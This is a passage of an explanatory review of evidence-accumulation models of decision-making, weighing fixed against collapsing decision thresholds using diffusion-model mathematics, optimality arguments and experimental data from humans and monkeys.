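# Collapsing decision bounds and urgency signals in lengthy deliberation

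## How evidence-accumulation models describe a decision

Evidence-accumulation models describe mathematically how people and animals choose between options when the information they have is noisy. Psychologists and neuroscientists use them to explain both which option a person picks and how long the person takes to pick it. These models share the assumption that a decision-maker adds up small, unreliable pieces of evidence and answers once there is enough. The models differ in how much evidence is enough, and especially in whether that amount stays the same while the person is still thinking.

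A person has to decide which of two written answers to the same question is better. As they read, they find points in favor of one or the other. If one answer is plainly superior, it soon builds a large lead and the person stops. If the answers are close, the lead stays near zero and the person keeps reading. On one view, a person who is still undecided after ten minutes needs as large a lead as they did at the start. On a second view, they will now settle for a smaller one. On a third, a growing urge to respond acts on mostly recent evidence, so whatever they read last has a disproportionate effect on their choice.

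In *Of monkeys and men*, Boehm, Hawkins and colleagues (2015) reviewed this dispute and found that nearly all applications over the previous four decades were based on the first view. They thought the case for growing impatience was promising in some tasks but unproven in general. The question is still open, and Krajbich's (2026) encyclopedia entry, *The Drift Diffusion Model*, lists it among the field's current debates.

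### The diffusion model

The standard model of a two-way choice is the diffusion model. It tracks a single quantity, the net evidence x, which is the evidence for the right option minus the evidence for the wrong one. At the start x is 0. Over each short stretch of time dt it changes by

dx = v dt + dW

Here v is the drift rate, the average speed at which evidence builds towards the right answer, which is high for easy cases and low for hard ones. dW is noise, a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance dt. The person stops as soon as x reaches +b, which gives the right answer, or −b, which gives the wrong one. The threshold b is also called a bound, boundary or criterion.

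Waiting helps because the drift adds up steadily while much of the noise cancels out. With v = 1 and time steps of 0.01, the drift adds 0.01 at each step, while the noise typically adds or subtracts 0.1, so a single step is almost worthless as a guide. After a hundred steps, the drift has contributed 1 and the noise about 1 in either direction. If the person had no threshold and continued for ten thousand steps, the drift would contribute 100 and the noise about 10 in either direction.

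A measured response time includes both the time spent accumulating evidence and the time needed to take in the display and make the response. The model adds the latter as non-decision time. In simple visual tasks, non-decision time is about a third of a second, but it is harder to estimate for text. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, note that it may depend on properties of the text. Someone comparing two long answers also gathers evidence by reading them, which makes it hard to separate perceiving from deciding.

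If the threshold is fixed, meaning that it keeps the same value for the whole decision, two short formulas follow. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give them in a slightly more general form, with the amount of noise left free:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2vb))

mean decision time = (b/v) tanh(vb)

For a given drift rate v, each unit of net evidence multiplies the odds of being right by exp(2v), so a person who stops at a bound b is right with odds of exp(2vb) to 1, which gives the accuracy formula. The formula for mean decision time comes from the average value of the accumulated evidence x at the moment of stopping. Noise pushes x up as often as down, so this average must equal v times the mean decision time. Since x always stops at +b or −b, the average also equals b times the difference between the shares of right and wrong answers. That difference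 is tanh(vb), so the mean decision time is b tanh(vb)/v. When v is 0 and the evidence favors neither answer, the mean decision time is b².

| Drift rate v | Threshold b | Right answers | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.24 |

With a drift rate of v = 1, halving the threshold cuts the mean decision time by about 70% and lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points. The threshold therefore controls the trade-off between speed and accuracy in the model.

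The second and third rows have the same accuracy because accuracy depends only on the product of v and b. A hasty judge of an easy pair is right as often as a careful judge of a pair that is twice as hard, but the careful judge takes four times as long. Researchers who train AI systems on human preferences have begun to use response times for this reason. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) models a person comparing two responses from a language model as a diffusion process, with v as the difference in how much the person values them. A quick choice then indicates a strong preference. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) uses a similar model with thresholds at plus and minus one half.

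Both papers assume that the threshold is fixed without showing that it is. The human data in Echenique and colleagues are choices between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later, which is a very different task from reading two essays. They concede that caution may vary between annotators or over time.

In the basic model, which has a single drift rate and a fixed threshold, wrong answers should take exactly as long as right ones, but in real data they seldom do. As Krajbich recounts, the psychologist Roger Ratcliff addressed this mismatch in 1978 by letting the drift rate vary from one decision to the next. Errors then come mostly from decisions with low drift rates, which are also slower.

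### Wald's test and the origin of the fixed threshold

The fixed threshold comes from a method that Abraham Wald and George Barnard developed independently during the Second World War for deciding between two hypotheses without setting the sample size in advance. For example, suppose one urn holds nine red balls for every white one, and another holds nine white balls for every red one. Someone draws balls from one of the urns, replacing each ball, and has to decide which urn it is. A red ball is nine times as likely to come from the mostly red urn, so each red multiplies the odds on that urn by nine and each white divides them by nine. Wald's sequential probability ratio test tracks the product of these factors and stops when it leaves a range chosen in advance. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which moves up or down one step per draw until it reaches an upper or lower limit.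 As the draws become more frequent and each one less informative, this process approaches the diffusion model.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that the sequential probability ratio test needs the fewest observations on average among all tests with the same error rates. A person with v = 1 who always answers after 0.76 units of time, however strong or weak the evidence is by then, is right 81% of the time. A person who instead stops at a threshold of b = 1 also takes 0.76 units on average but is right 88% of the time. Reaching 88% with a fixed stopping time would take about 1.39 units. The threshold works better because the person answers quickly when the evidence happens to be clear and takes longer when it is mixed.

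The proof assumes that the person knows how informative each draw is, as they do when someone has told them what is in the urns. Drugowitsch (2015), in *Notes on Normative Solutions to the Speed-Accuracy Trade-off in Perceptual Decision-Making*, shows that constant thresholds are the best policy when the reliability of the evidence is known and each moment of deliberation carries the same penalty. This result does not apply when hard and easy cases are mixed without labels, and the argument for a falling threshold starts from that case.

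### Evidence and belief

The same amount of evidence can justify different levels of confidence. In the urns above, a single red ball makes it 90% likely that the urn is the mostly red one. If the urns were 55:45 and 45:55, it would take eleven more reds than whites to reach 90%. Hanks, Mazurek and colleagues (2011), in *Elapsed Decision Time Affects the Weighting of Prior Probability*, point out that the same is true of the diffusion model, where the same threshold corresponds to a different probability of being right at each level of difficulty.

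If the person knows the difficulty, the distinction hardly matters. Belief then depends on x alone, and a fixed threshold on evidence is also a fixed threshold on belief. If the person does not know it, elapsed time comes into the calculation. Drugowitsch treats the case where drift rates vary between decisions along a bell curve centred on zero, with the sign of the drift marking which option is right. The probability that the leading option is the right one is then

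Φ( x / √(t + 1/s²) )

where x is the size of its lead, t is the time so far, s² is the variance of the drift rates, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a score into a probability. With s² = 1, a lead of 1 means an 81% chance of being right if it took a quarter of a unit of time to build up, 76% if it took one unit, and 67% if it took four. The lead is the same size in all three cases, but a lead that was slow to arrive probably comes from a hard case.

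So a person with a fixed evidence threshold accepts less certainty the longer a decision takes. To decide only when 76% sure, they would have to raise the threshold from 1 after one unit of time to about 1.6 after four. The phrase "people settle for less as time passes" could refer to either evidence or certainty. The dispute is about whether the evidence threshold falls, which would lower certainty at the time of decision even further.

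### The random-dot motion task

Much of the evidence about thresholds comes from a visual task in which an observer watches a patch of flickering dots and judges whether the patch as a whole is moving left or right. Some of the dots move together in one direction, while the rest jump to random places. The proportion that move together, called the coherence, sets the difficulty. The direction is obvious at 50% coherence, but at 3% the patch looks like television static.

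Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005) ran a typical version of the random-dot motion task in *The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy of a perceptual decision*. Six observers fixed their eyes on the centre of a screen and answered when ready by looking at a target on the left or right. Coherence varied randomly across trials between 0 and 51.2%. The experimenters assumed that drift rate is proportional to coherence and fitted the two fixed-threshold formulas to each observer's accuracy and response times. On average, the threshold was 0.71, the non-decision time was 0.35 seconds, and the drift rate was about 21 times the coherence.

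With those averages, the formulas give a drift rate of about 1.3 at 6.4% coherence, which predicts 87% correct answers and a decision time of 0.39 seconds, or 0.74 seconds with non-decision time included. At 51.2% coherence, there are almost no errors and the decision takes 0.07 seconds. At zero coherence, there is no signal, and noise alone carries x to one of the thresholds in half a second.

The task is popular because the experimenter controls the drift rate, there is a right answer, and a new trial can start every few seconds. It also has a weakness that causes much of the later argument. The experimenter knows how strong the motion was on average but cannot see the noisy samples that reached the observer's brain, so researchers have to infer how much evidence the observer had when they stopped from the pattern of response times and errors.

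### Three ways for a threshold to be lower

A person who decides to be quick can set a lower threshold from the start, such as a b of 0.5 instead of 1, and keep it there. Palmer and colleagues produced this by asking two observers, who had co-written the paper, to aim for an average response time of 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds on the weakest motion. The fitted threshold rose from about 0.5 under the fastest instruction to about 1.3 under the slowest, while the observers' sensitivity to motion barely changed. By the b² rule, this increases the decision time for pure noise from 0.25 to 1.7 seconds.

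A threshold can also fall during a single decision, for example from 1 towards 0.5 while the person is still undecided. Someone who decides early then needs more evidence than someone who decides late. Researchers call this a collapsing bound, and they disagree about whether people's thresholds fall this way.

The threshold can also fall from one decision to the next while staying constant within each. A judge might use b = 1 throughout the first case of the morning and b = 0.5 throughout the last case of the afternoon. Tiredness or boredom could cause such a drop.

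All three make people faster and less accurate on average, so distinguishing them requires data on how accuracy varies with response time, not just averages. If every case has a drift rate of 1 and the threshold falls from 1 to 0.5 within each decision, the earliest answers are right 88% of the time and the latest 73%. If the threshold instead drops from 1 to 0.5 between morning and afternoon, the quick answers come mostly from the afternoon and are less accurate than the slow ones. If a judge speeds up over the course of a day, that is therefore not evidence of a threshold that falls within a decision, and pooling the whole day's cases could even hide one.

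## The case for a fixed threshold

The main defenders of the fixed threshold are psychologists, including Roger Ratcliff, Philip Smith, Scott Brown, Guy Hawkins and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers. They accept that people set a lower threshold when they want to be quick, but they think the threshold normally stays where it was set until the person answers. They argue that fixed-threshold models have fitted people's choices for decades, and that a falling threshold adds parameters that may only fit noise. They also argue that the standard model can already explain why errors are slow without a falling threshold.

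### Decades of good fits

For nearly fifty years, researchers have fitted the fixed-threshold model to choices between consumer goods, eyewitness testimony, memory tests, visual judgments and dozens of other tasks. *Revisiting the evidence for collapsing boundaries and urgency signals in perceptual decision-making* (Hawkins, Forstmann and colleagues, 2015) reports "no systematic misfit between model and data" across all this work.

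To fit the data well, a model must match more than the averages. In *Sequential Sampling Models in Cognitive Neuroscience*, Forstmann, Ratcliff and Wagenmakers (2016) describe several patterns that appear in almost every quick two-choice task, such as judging whether a string of letters is a word, and that the standard model reproduces. Response times have a long tail of slow answers, which gets longer as the task gets harder. Anything that speeds up right answers also speeds up wrong ones. Errors are often slower than right answers on difficult tasks, but pressure to be quick can reverse this.

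The geometry of the model produces the long tail of slow decisions. Without noise, evidence that grows by 1.5 per unit of time reaches a threshold of 1 after 0.67 units. At a rate of 1 it takes 1 unit, and at 0.5 it takes 2. Each equal drop in the rate adds more time than the one before, so the times of slow decisions are more spread out than those of quick ones.

According to Forstmann and colleagues, the model is much less flexible than its number of parameters suggests, because experimenters usually let only the drift rate change with difficulty and only the threshold change with instructions to hurry. Ratcliff has also made up plausible-looking data that the model could not fit.

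The model has changed how psychologists explain why older adults respond more slowly than young adults. The usual explanation had been a decline in almost all mental processes. When Ratcliff and his co-workers fitted the model to judgments about words, memories and quantities, they found that older adults had drift rates no lower than those of young adults. The older adults were slower because they set higher thresholds and had longer non-decision times. In some other tasks, such as telling letters apart, older adults did have lower drift rates.

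However, most of these studies fitted only the fixed-threshold model, so they cannot settle the dispute. A fixed threshold described their data well enough, but a falling one might have done equally well. Hawkins and colleagues compared the two directly and favored the fixed threshold overall, though the result varied between tasks.

### How slow errors arise without a falling threshold

Ratcliff explained slow errors by proposing that the drift rate varies between decisions. *Modeling Response Times for Two-Choice Decisions* (Ratcliff and Rouder, 1998) gives an example with two drift rates. Responses average 400 milliseconds and 95% accuracy at the higher rate, and 600 milliseconds and 80% accuracy at the lower one. At each rate, right and wrong answers are equally fast.

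With 100 trials of each kind, there are 5 errors at 400 milliseconds and 20 at 600, so the average error takes 560 milliseconds. The correct answers are split more evenly, with 95 at 400 milliseconds and 80 at 600, so they average 491 milliseconds.

The same mixture makes accuracy fall with response time. Suppose the threshold stays at b = 1, and half the cases are easy (drift rate 2) and half are hard (drift rate 0.5). The fixed-threshold formulas give 98% right answers and a mean decision time of 0.48 for the easy cases, and 73% and 0.92 for the hard ones. Within each group, quick and slow answers are equally accurate, because at a given drift rate the same lead always means the same odds of being right. Accuracy falls overall because more of the slow answers come from hard cases.

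Compared with pure noise, a drift rate of v multiplies the probability of first reaching a threshold at time t by exp(vb − v²t/2) for +b and by exp(−vb − v²t/2) for −b. Averaging the two gives cosh(vb) exp(−v²t/2), where cosh(vb) is the average of exp(vb) and exp(−vb). The last factor shrinks fastest when v is high, so the easy cases run out first. In this example, the ratio of easy to hard cases among decisions that end at time t is

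easy / hard = 3.34 exp(−1.875t)

| Decision time | Share from easy cases | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 68% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 87% |
| 1 | 34% | 82% |
| 2 | 7% | 75% |

The threshold never moved, but someone who saw only the first and last columns might conclude that the person had started deciding on less evidence. In the simulations in *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* (2014), accuracy also fell steadily with response time when the threshold was constant and drift rate varied enough.

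An experimenter who sets the difficulty can analyze easy and hard trials separately. But errors are often slow even among trials of the same difficulty, so the standard model assumes that the drift rate also varies among those trials, following a normal distribution. It may vary because a person is less attentive on some trials or remembers some words better than others.

*Can Systematic Drift Rate Variability Replace Random Variability* (Sun, Feuerriegel and Osth, 2026) reviews evidence that drift rate varies from trial to trial. When Ratcliff and colleagues showed people the same stimulus twice, many trials apart, performance differed somewhat between the two showings. Jeffrey Starns had people judge whether a display held more or fewer than 50 asterisks, and he varied the number of asterisks more in some conditions than in others. The model's estimates of drift variability were higher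 in the conditions where the number varied more.

Their own test was less favorable. They analyzed data from 132 people who had studied lists of words and then judged whether particular words had been on them. Failures to recognize a studied word took 253 milliseconds longer than correct recognitions. The researchers gave the model information about each trial, such as how common the word was, how long ago the person had studied it and their brain activity. For studied words, these measures captured variation in drift rate that was 81% as large as the random variation in the standard model. If real differences in evidence caused the slow errors, adding the measures should have shrunk the random variation towards zero, as it did in simulations, but the variation barely shrank.

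So drift variability probably does not explain all the slow errors in that task. A falling threshold could contribute, but so could competition in which evidence for one option suppresses the other. Sun and colleagues also cite earlier comparisons in which models with an urgency signal did no better than the standard model.

Errors can also be faster than correct answers, mostly when the task is easy and people are hurrying. The standard model explains this by letting the starting point vary. Errors are common and quick when x starts near the wrong threshold. They are rare and slow when it starts near the right one, so most errors are quick. A falling threshold cannot produce this pattern on its own, because it makes late answers less accurate, which makes errors slower than correct answers.

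### The cost of extra parameters

A model with a falling threshold needs at least one extra parameter to set how fast the threshold falls, and often others for when the fall starts and its shape. Since a fixed threshold is the special case where the fall is zero, the more flexible model always fits at least as well, even if the participants had fixed thresholds. If the slowest few responses happen to include more errors than usual, the fitted threshold will slope downwards.

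Researchers therefore penalize models for extra parameters, often using the Bayesian information criterion, whose penalty grows with the amount of data. With 1,000 decisions, one extra parameter has to make the data about 32 times as probable to be worth including, and two have to make them 1,000 times as probable. In *Comparing fixed and collapsing boundary versions of the diffusion model*, Voskuilen, Ratcliff and Smith (2016) found that this measure favored the fixed threshold in all their experiments. Boehm and colleagues similarly point out that when the best-fitting falling threshold hardly falls, the two models predict nearly the same thing, so the added complexity has no benefit.

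The standard model is not especially simple either. Besides drift rate, threshold, starting point and non-decision time, it has three parameters for how much the drift rate, starting point and non-decision time vary. If a falling threshold explained slow errors, a modeler could remove drift variability and might end up with no more parameters than before. The best reply from defenders of the fixed threshold is that drift rates vary whether or not thresholds fall. Some words are more memorable than others, for example, so a realistic model with a falling threshold would still need drift variability.

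A model whose threshold can take any shape may also explain too many different results. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2014) demonstrated this in *Time-varying boundaries for diffusion models of decision making and response time* using accumulator models, an alternative to the diffusion model. An accumulator model keeps a separate running total for each option and stops when either total reaches a fixed level, however close the other one is.

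A best-of-five tennis match has a fixed threshold, since the first player to win three sets wins the match. But an observer who tracked only the difference in sets would see a falling threshold. The winner leads by three sets if the match ends after three, by two if it ends after four, and by one if it ends after five. A judge who stops on finding three good points in favor of either answer would also appear to lower their standard over time, although it never changes. The psychologist A. R. Pike proved the general version of this equivalence in 1968.

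Zhang and colleagues extended the idea to continuous evidence. They generated choices and response times from an accumulator model with constant thresholds, then worked forward in small time steps to find the thresholds that made a diffusion model produce the same data. The match was very close in all four examples. The thresholds they found were usually asymmetric, which is awkward because a person cannot know in advance which threshold corresponds to the correct answer. When they required symmetry, the match stayed close for weak evidence but was less exact for strong evidence.

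A fitted threshold may therefore fall even when the person is applying a constant standard to a different quantity. This is a smaller problem for studies that allow only a simple curve for the threshold. Defenders of the standard model rely on the same kind of restriction, because the psychologists Matt Jones and Ehtibar Dzhafarov showed that the standard model could also fit almost anything if its drift rates could vary in any way.

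### When the evidence favors neither option

The fixed threshold is least plausible when the evidence favors neither option. The drift rate is then zero, and a person with a fixed threshold decides only when noise carries x to it. One decision in a hundred takes about four times as long as the average, and one in a thousand nearly six times. Zhang and colleagues consider these long decisions a problem for theory, since more sampling cannot help, and for fitting real data.

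A fixed threshold can make some decisions very long, and how serious this is depends on the threshold's height. Palmer and colleagues' observers had such low thresholds that, for dots with no overall motion, only about one decision in a thousand should last three seconds, which is not absurd. But a judge who averages ten minutes to choose between equally good essays would spend nearly an hour on one pair in a thousand.

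If drift rates vary between trials, a fixed threshold predicts fewer very long decisions. A display with equal evidence for both sides may still look slightly brighter or darker to someone on a given trial, which pushes x towards one threshold. With b = 1 and no drift, 0.9% of decisions last longer than four units of time. If drift rates vary around zero with a variance of 1, the figure is about 0.4%.

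Defenders of a fixed threshold can also say that very slow decisions are too rare to matter much, and Boehm and colleagues note that people may gain little by lowering their thresholds. It is hard to check how rare these decisions are, because researchers often discard very slow responses as lapses of attention. Sun and colleagues, for example, dropped every response over two seconds from their memory data.

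Ratcliff and Rouder limit the model's scope instead. They designed it mainly for decisions that take less than a second, and suggest that much longer ones probably involve several attempts. A person who fails to decide, or who reaches an answer without enough confidence, may start again with different information or a different threshold. This avoids the endless decision but concedes a lot, because the threshold is falling in steps if each new attempt has a lower one than the last.

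People may also keep a fixed threshold for a while and then give up and guess. Mathematically, the threshold stays flat and then suddenly drops to zero. Zhang and colleagues found something close to this when they applied their method to data from Ratcliff and Rouder, in which three people each made about 8,000 judgments of whether a patch of black and white dots was bright or dark. They used only the patches with equal numbers of black and white dots. For all three people, the thresholds that reproduced the response times stayed level for a long period and then dropped sharply.

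The paper calls these thresholds "indicative rather than definitive", and the late drop is the least certain part. The method calculates each point of the threshold from the ones before it, so errors build up over time. It also assumes that the drift rate was zero. If drift rates varied, there would be fewer very slow responses, and the method would represent the shortage as a falling threshold.

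They first smoothed each person's response times by fitting a Weibull curve, a standard statistical distribution, and this may have added to the drop. A Weibull curve that rises to a peak before declining, as response times normally do, implies that the chance of answering in the next moment keeps growing without limit. With a fixed threshold and no drift, that chance levels off, so the method could hardly have produced a threshold that stayed flat to the end.

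## The case for a threshold that falls with time

A fixed threshold does worst on decisions that take a long time because the evidence is weak. The main proponents of a falling threshold are neuroscientists, including Jan Drugowitsch, Michael Shadlen and Alexandre Pouget. They argue that people who do not know in advance how hard a decision is can infer it from the time they have already spent. A decision that is still open after a long time is probably a hard one, and on hard decisions more time adds little accuracy. If time is worth anything, the person should then settle for a smaller lead in the evidence.

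The argument for a falling threshold is about the best way to decide, which may not be how people do decide. It also depends on the mix of cases and the penalty for taking longer. Under other assumptions, the best threshold can be flat or even rise.

### Inferring difficulty from elapsed time

Suppose half of all cases are easy, with a drift rate of 2, and half are hard, with a drift rate of 0.2. The person cannot tell which kind they are facing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, has them weight each possibility by how well it predicts the evidence so far. For a case with drift rate v, a lead of x after time t gets a weight of

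exp(vx − v²t/2) if the leading answer is right

exp(−vx − v²t/2) if the leading answer is wrong

As in the earlier mixture of easy and hard cases, the term v²t/2 lowers the weight of an easy case more than that of a hard one as time passes. If neither answer leads after one unit of time (x = 0, t = 1), the weight is exp(−2) = 0.14 for an easy case and exp(−0.02) = 0.98 for a hard one. The chance that the case is hard therefore rises from 50% to 88%, and it reaches 98% if neither answer leads after two units.

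This makes additional time less useful. Starting from a tie, the evidence from one more unit of time favors the right answer 98% of the time in an easy case but only 58% of the time in a hard one. At the start, when both kinds of case are equally likely, one unit of time raises the chance of being right from 50% to 78%. If neither answer leads after one unit, the next unit raises the chance from 50% to only 63%, or to 59% if neither leads after two.

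The same inference applies when one answer is ahead. With a lead of 1, the leading answer has a 98% chance of being right if the case is easy and a 60% chance if it is hard. If the lead is still 1 as time passes, confidence in that answer falls from 98% towards 60%.

| Time taken to reach a lead of 1 | Chance that the case is hard | Chance that the leading answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42% | 82% |
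| 1 | 66% | 73% |
| 2 | 93% | 62% |
| 4 | over 99% | 60% |

Confidence at a fixed lead falls with time here, as it did when drift rates followed a bell curve. To show that the lead required for a decision should also shrink, we have to include a penalty for deliberating longer.

The calculation needs only the lead and the elapsed time, regardless of whether the evidence arrived steadily or swung back and forth. In *The Cost of Accumulating Evidence in Perceptual Decision Making*, Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2012) prove that this remains true when the person would have stopped earlier if the evidence had reached a threshold. In principle, then, someone could follow the best policy by tracking the lead and the elapsed time, without working out how hard the case is.

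### Comparing an answer now with waiting

To find the best threshold, theorists use dynamic programming, a method that the mathematician Richard Bellman developed for problems in which each choice affects later ones. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns nothing, and each unit of time costs c. Let g be the person's belief that the first option is right. Choosing that option now is worth g on average, and choosing the other is worth 1 − g. Waiting for a short time dt is worth the average value of the position the person will then be in, minus the cost of the delay. The value of having belief g at time t is the best of these:

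V(g, t) = max[ g, 1 − g, E V(g′, t + dt) − c dt ]

Here g′ is the belief after the next piece of evidence, and E is the average over what that evidence might be. The person should wait as long as the third term is the largest. Evidence is useful only if it might change the answer, which is likely when g is near one half and unlikely when g is near 0 or 1. The rule therefore produces two thresholds on belief with a waiting zone between them.

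The equation defines V in terms of its own later values, so theorists solve it backwards from a time when the person must answer. In a small example, one urn holds seven red balls for every three white, and the other holds three red for every seven white. Each draw reduces the payoff by 0.03. A lead of one ball makes the favored urn 70% likely, and a lead of two makes it 84% likely.

If only one draw remains and the lead is one, the next ball will either extend the lead or cancel it. Neither result would make the person prefer the other urn, so the person should answer without drawing. If two draws remain and the lead is still one, two balls of the other color would reverse it. Drawing is then worth 0.74 after costs, compared with 0.70 for answering, so the person should draw. At a lead of two, answering is worth 0.845 and drawing is worth at most 0.841, even with unlimited draws. The best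 threshold is therefore a lead of two until one draw remains, when it drops to one.

Without a limit on draws, there is no last draw to work back from, so the threshold stays at two. The threshold is also constant in any other task with a known difficulty, a constant penalty for time and no deadline, because a person who is 70% sure faces the same prospects after three draws as after three hundred. This holds whether the threshold is set on evidence or on belief.

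### Deadlines, mixed difficulty and rising costs

In the urn example, a known limit on draws was enough to lower the threshold. Frazier and Yu (2007), in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, prove a more general result for deadlines whose timing is uncertain. The uncertainty may come from outside or from the person's poor sense of time. In their model, the penalty is 1 for an error, c for each unit of delay, and d for missing the deadline. The person knows how difficult the task is and how likely the deadline is to fall at each moment.

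The proof compares the expected loss from stopping with the expected loss from continuing at each level of belief. When the person is certain of the answer, continuing only adds to the loss. The loss from continuing is also a concave function of belief, meaning that its graph never curves upwards. The beliefs at which continuing is best, if there are any, therefore form a single interval around one half. One step later the deadline is closer, so the loss from continuing has risen by at least c, while the loss from stopping has risen by exactly c. This means the interval can never widen. If the deadline is certain to come eventually, the interval shrinks to nothing and the person should guess.

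The theorem holds under two conditions. First, the penalty for missing the deadline must be at least half the penalty for an error, since otherwise an unsure person might prefer to run out of time. Second, if the deadline hasn't yet arrived, the chance that it arrives in the next moment must never fall as time passes. A manager who usually asks for a verdict after five minutes, but sometimes forgets for an hour, violates the second condition. Someone still undisturbed after five minutes can expect to have much more time, so their threshold could reasonably rise.

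In simulations, Frazier and Yu found that more uncertainty about the deadline makes the best threshold fall earlier. The size of the penalty for missing the deadline has a weaker effect, roughly proportional to the penalty's logarithm, because answering slightly earlier makes a miss much less likely. They predict that people with a poorer sense of time will answer sooner and make more errors.

Drugowitsch and colleagues show that when difficulty varies between cases, the best threshold on belief falls towards one half even if there is no time limit and the penalty for each extra moment is constant. At first, the case might be an easy one in which the evidence will soon become clear. This becomes less likely as time passes, and a person who is still only 60% sure should eventually decide at that level of confidence. The threshold falls more steeply when cases are harder on average.

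The threshold also falls more steeply when other cases are waiting. If someone makes many decisions in a row and wants the highest reward rate, meaning the most reward per unit of time overall, time spent on one case delays the rewards from the others. Drugowitsch shows that this is equivalent to raising the cost of time from c to c + ρ, where ρ is the reward rate. A person who could earn 0.5 per unit of time elsewhere gives up that much reward for each extra unit of thought, on top of the effort. Long gaps between cases weaken the effect, because a little extra thought then makes less difference to the total time.

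Attending may also become more of a burden during a decision, for example because concentration becomes harder to sustain. A growing burden lowers the threshold even if the person knows the difficulty and has no deadline. If difficulty varies as well, the threshold falls faster than it would for either reason alone.

### Choices between options of different value

So far, every right answer has earned the same reward. But when someone chooses between two nearly equal lunches, picking the worse one makes almost no difference. This strengthens the case for ending deliberation when a decision is slow.

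Suppose the drift rate is the difference in value between the two options, and these differences are normally distributed with mean zero and variance s². If one option leads by x after time t, the best estimate of the difference is x/(t + 1/s²). With s² = 1, a lead of 1 suggests a difference of 0.8 after a quarter of a unit of time, 0.5 after one unit, and 0.2 after four. If the options are still tied, learning their exact values would improve the choice by 0.36 on average after a quarter of a unit, but by only 0.18 after four units. New evidence also moves the estimate less as time passes, because it is combined with more earlier evidence.

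Under these assumptions, the best policy is a diffusion model with falling thresholds. Only the difference between the options determines when to stop and which to choose, so choosing between two excellent meals takes as long as choosing between two poor ones that differ by the same amount. If the person wants the highest reward rate over many choices, the general quality of the options also matters. When most options are good, every delay postpones a valuable reward, so the thresholds should be lower throughout.

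### The cost of time in monkeys and people

The theory derives the best threshold from the cost of time. Drugowitsch and colleagues instead assumed that the observed behavior was the best possible and inferred the cost of time from it. They used data from two monkeys and from the six people in Palmer, Huk and Shadlen's experiment, all judging the direction of moving dots.

They first fitted a diffusion model whose threshold could change freely over time. From this they calculated how often answers given at each moment should be right, and took that as the decision-maker's confidence in the answer on stopping. Answering and waiting must be equally attractive at the threshold, so they could work out the cost of time at each moment from the confidence at that moment.

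The estimated cost eventually rose with time in both monkeys and in people. In one monkey it was nearly level for about 0.4 seconds and then climbed steeply, and in the other the climb began at about 0.65 seconds. In people it was level for about 0.2 seconds, dipped slightly and then rose almost in a straight line, about half as steeply as in the second monkey and a fifth as steeply as in the first. The general pattern was the same whether the researchers assumed that errors were just unrewarded or as unpleasant as losing one or two rewards.

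The monkeys' behavior gives some independent support for the idea that watching the dots is a burden. The experimenters withheld the reward until a minimum time had passed since the dots appeared, so a very quick answer did not bring it any sooner. One monkey still gave 51% of its answers before that time, and the other gave 92%. If watching had been no burden, they could have improved their accuracy by watching longer, with no drawback.

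The evidence that the cost rises is weaker, because the method assumes that the monkeys and people were behaving optimally. A threshold that fell because of habit or boredom would also look like a rising cost. The assumption is especially doubtful for the people, whose pay did not depend on their performance. Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) avoid this problem in *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making* by changing the cost of time themselves.

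The estimates also depend on the fitted thresholds. The flexible model had 11 or 12 more parameters than the fixed-threshold model, and it fitted the data from every monkey and person better even after a penalty for the extra parameters. But the fixed-threshold model was the simplest version. It would have been a stronger competitor with the variation in drift rate that Ratcliff uses to explain slow errors. The researchers also fitted it with a method designed to match accuracy and average response times, then scored it on the full spread of response times.

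### Common shapes for a falling threshold

Dynamic programming usually gives the best threshold as a list of numbers, with no simple formula. Researchers who want to fit a falling threshold to data therefore tend to choose a curve with few parameters. Starting from a height of b₀, three common choices are

linear: b(t) = b₀ − rt

exponential: b(t) = b₀ exp(−t/τ)

Weibull: b(t) = b₀ exp(−(t/λ)^k)

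A linear threshold falls by the same amount in each unit of time until it reaches zero. An exponential threshold falls by the same proportion, so it drops fastest at the start. The Weibull curve has an extra parameter, k, that controls when the drop happens. With k = 1 it matches the exponential curve, and with a large k it stays level for a while and then drops sharply. Researchers often add a lower limit so that the threshold levels off above zero.

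The table shows all three shapes with a starting height of 1 and a height of 0.5 after two units of time. The Weibull curve has k = 4.

| Time | Linear | Exponential | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.03 |

The choice of curve can affect the result. If someone keeps a constant threshold for a long time and then gives up, the Weibull curve would fit well and the exponential badly. A researcher who tried only the exponential might wrongly conclude that the person's threshold was fixed. Drugowitsch and colleagues avoided choosing a shape by adding ten overlapping bumps of adjustable height, which is why their model needed so many parameters. One monkey's fitted threshold fell from the start, while the other's rose slightly before falling, a pattern that none of the three simple curves can produce.

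### Mixes of difficulty that give a flat or rising threshold

Mixed difficulty makes the best threshold on belief fall with time, but the dispute is about the threshold on evidence, which can move the other way. The same lead in evidence supports a weaker belief as time passes. The evidence threshold therefore falls only if the best threshold on belief falls faster than belief at a fixed lead, and it rises if the belief threshold falls more slowly.

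Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues (2017), in *Time-varying decision boundaries*, worked out which mixes have which effect. They imagined a financial adviser who watches an asset move up or down one step at a time and then recommends buying or selling. Observations are free, but the adviser wants to make as many correct recommendations as possible in the time available. After each recommendation, the next asset appears only after a delay that lasts as long as 150 observations.

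If every rising asset goes up on 70% of steps and every falling one on 30%, the best threshold is a constant lead of five steps in one direction over the other. If half the assets instead move at random, the best threshold starts at four and falls to zero by the 44th observation. An adviser who has seen equal numbers of ups and downs at that point can be 98% sure that the asset is one of the random ones.

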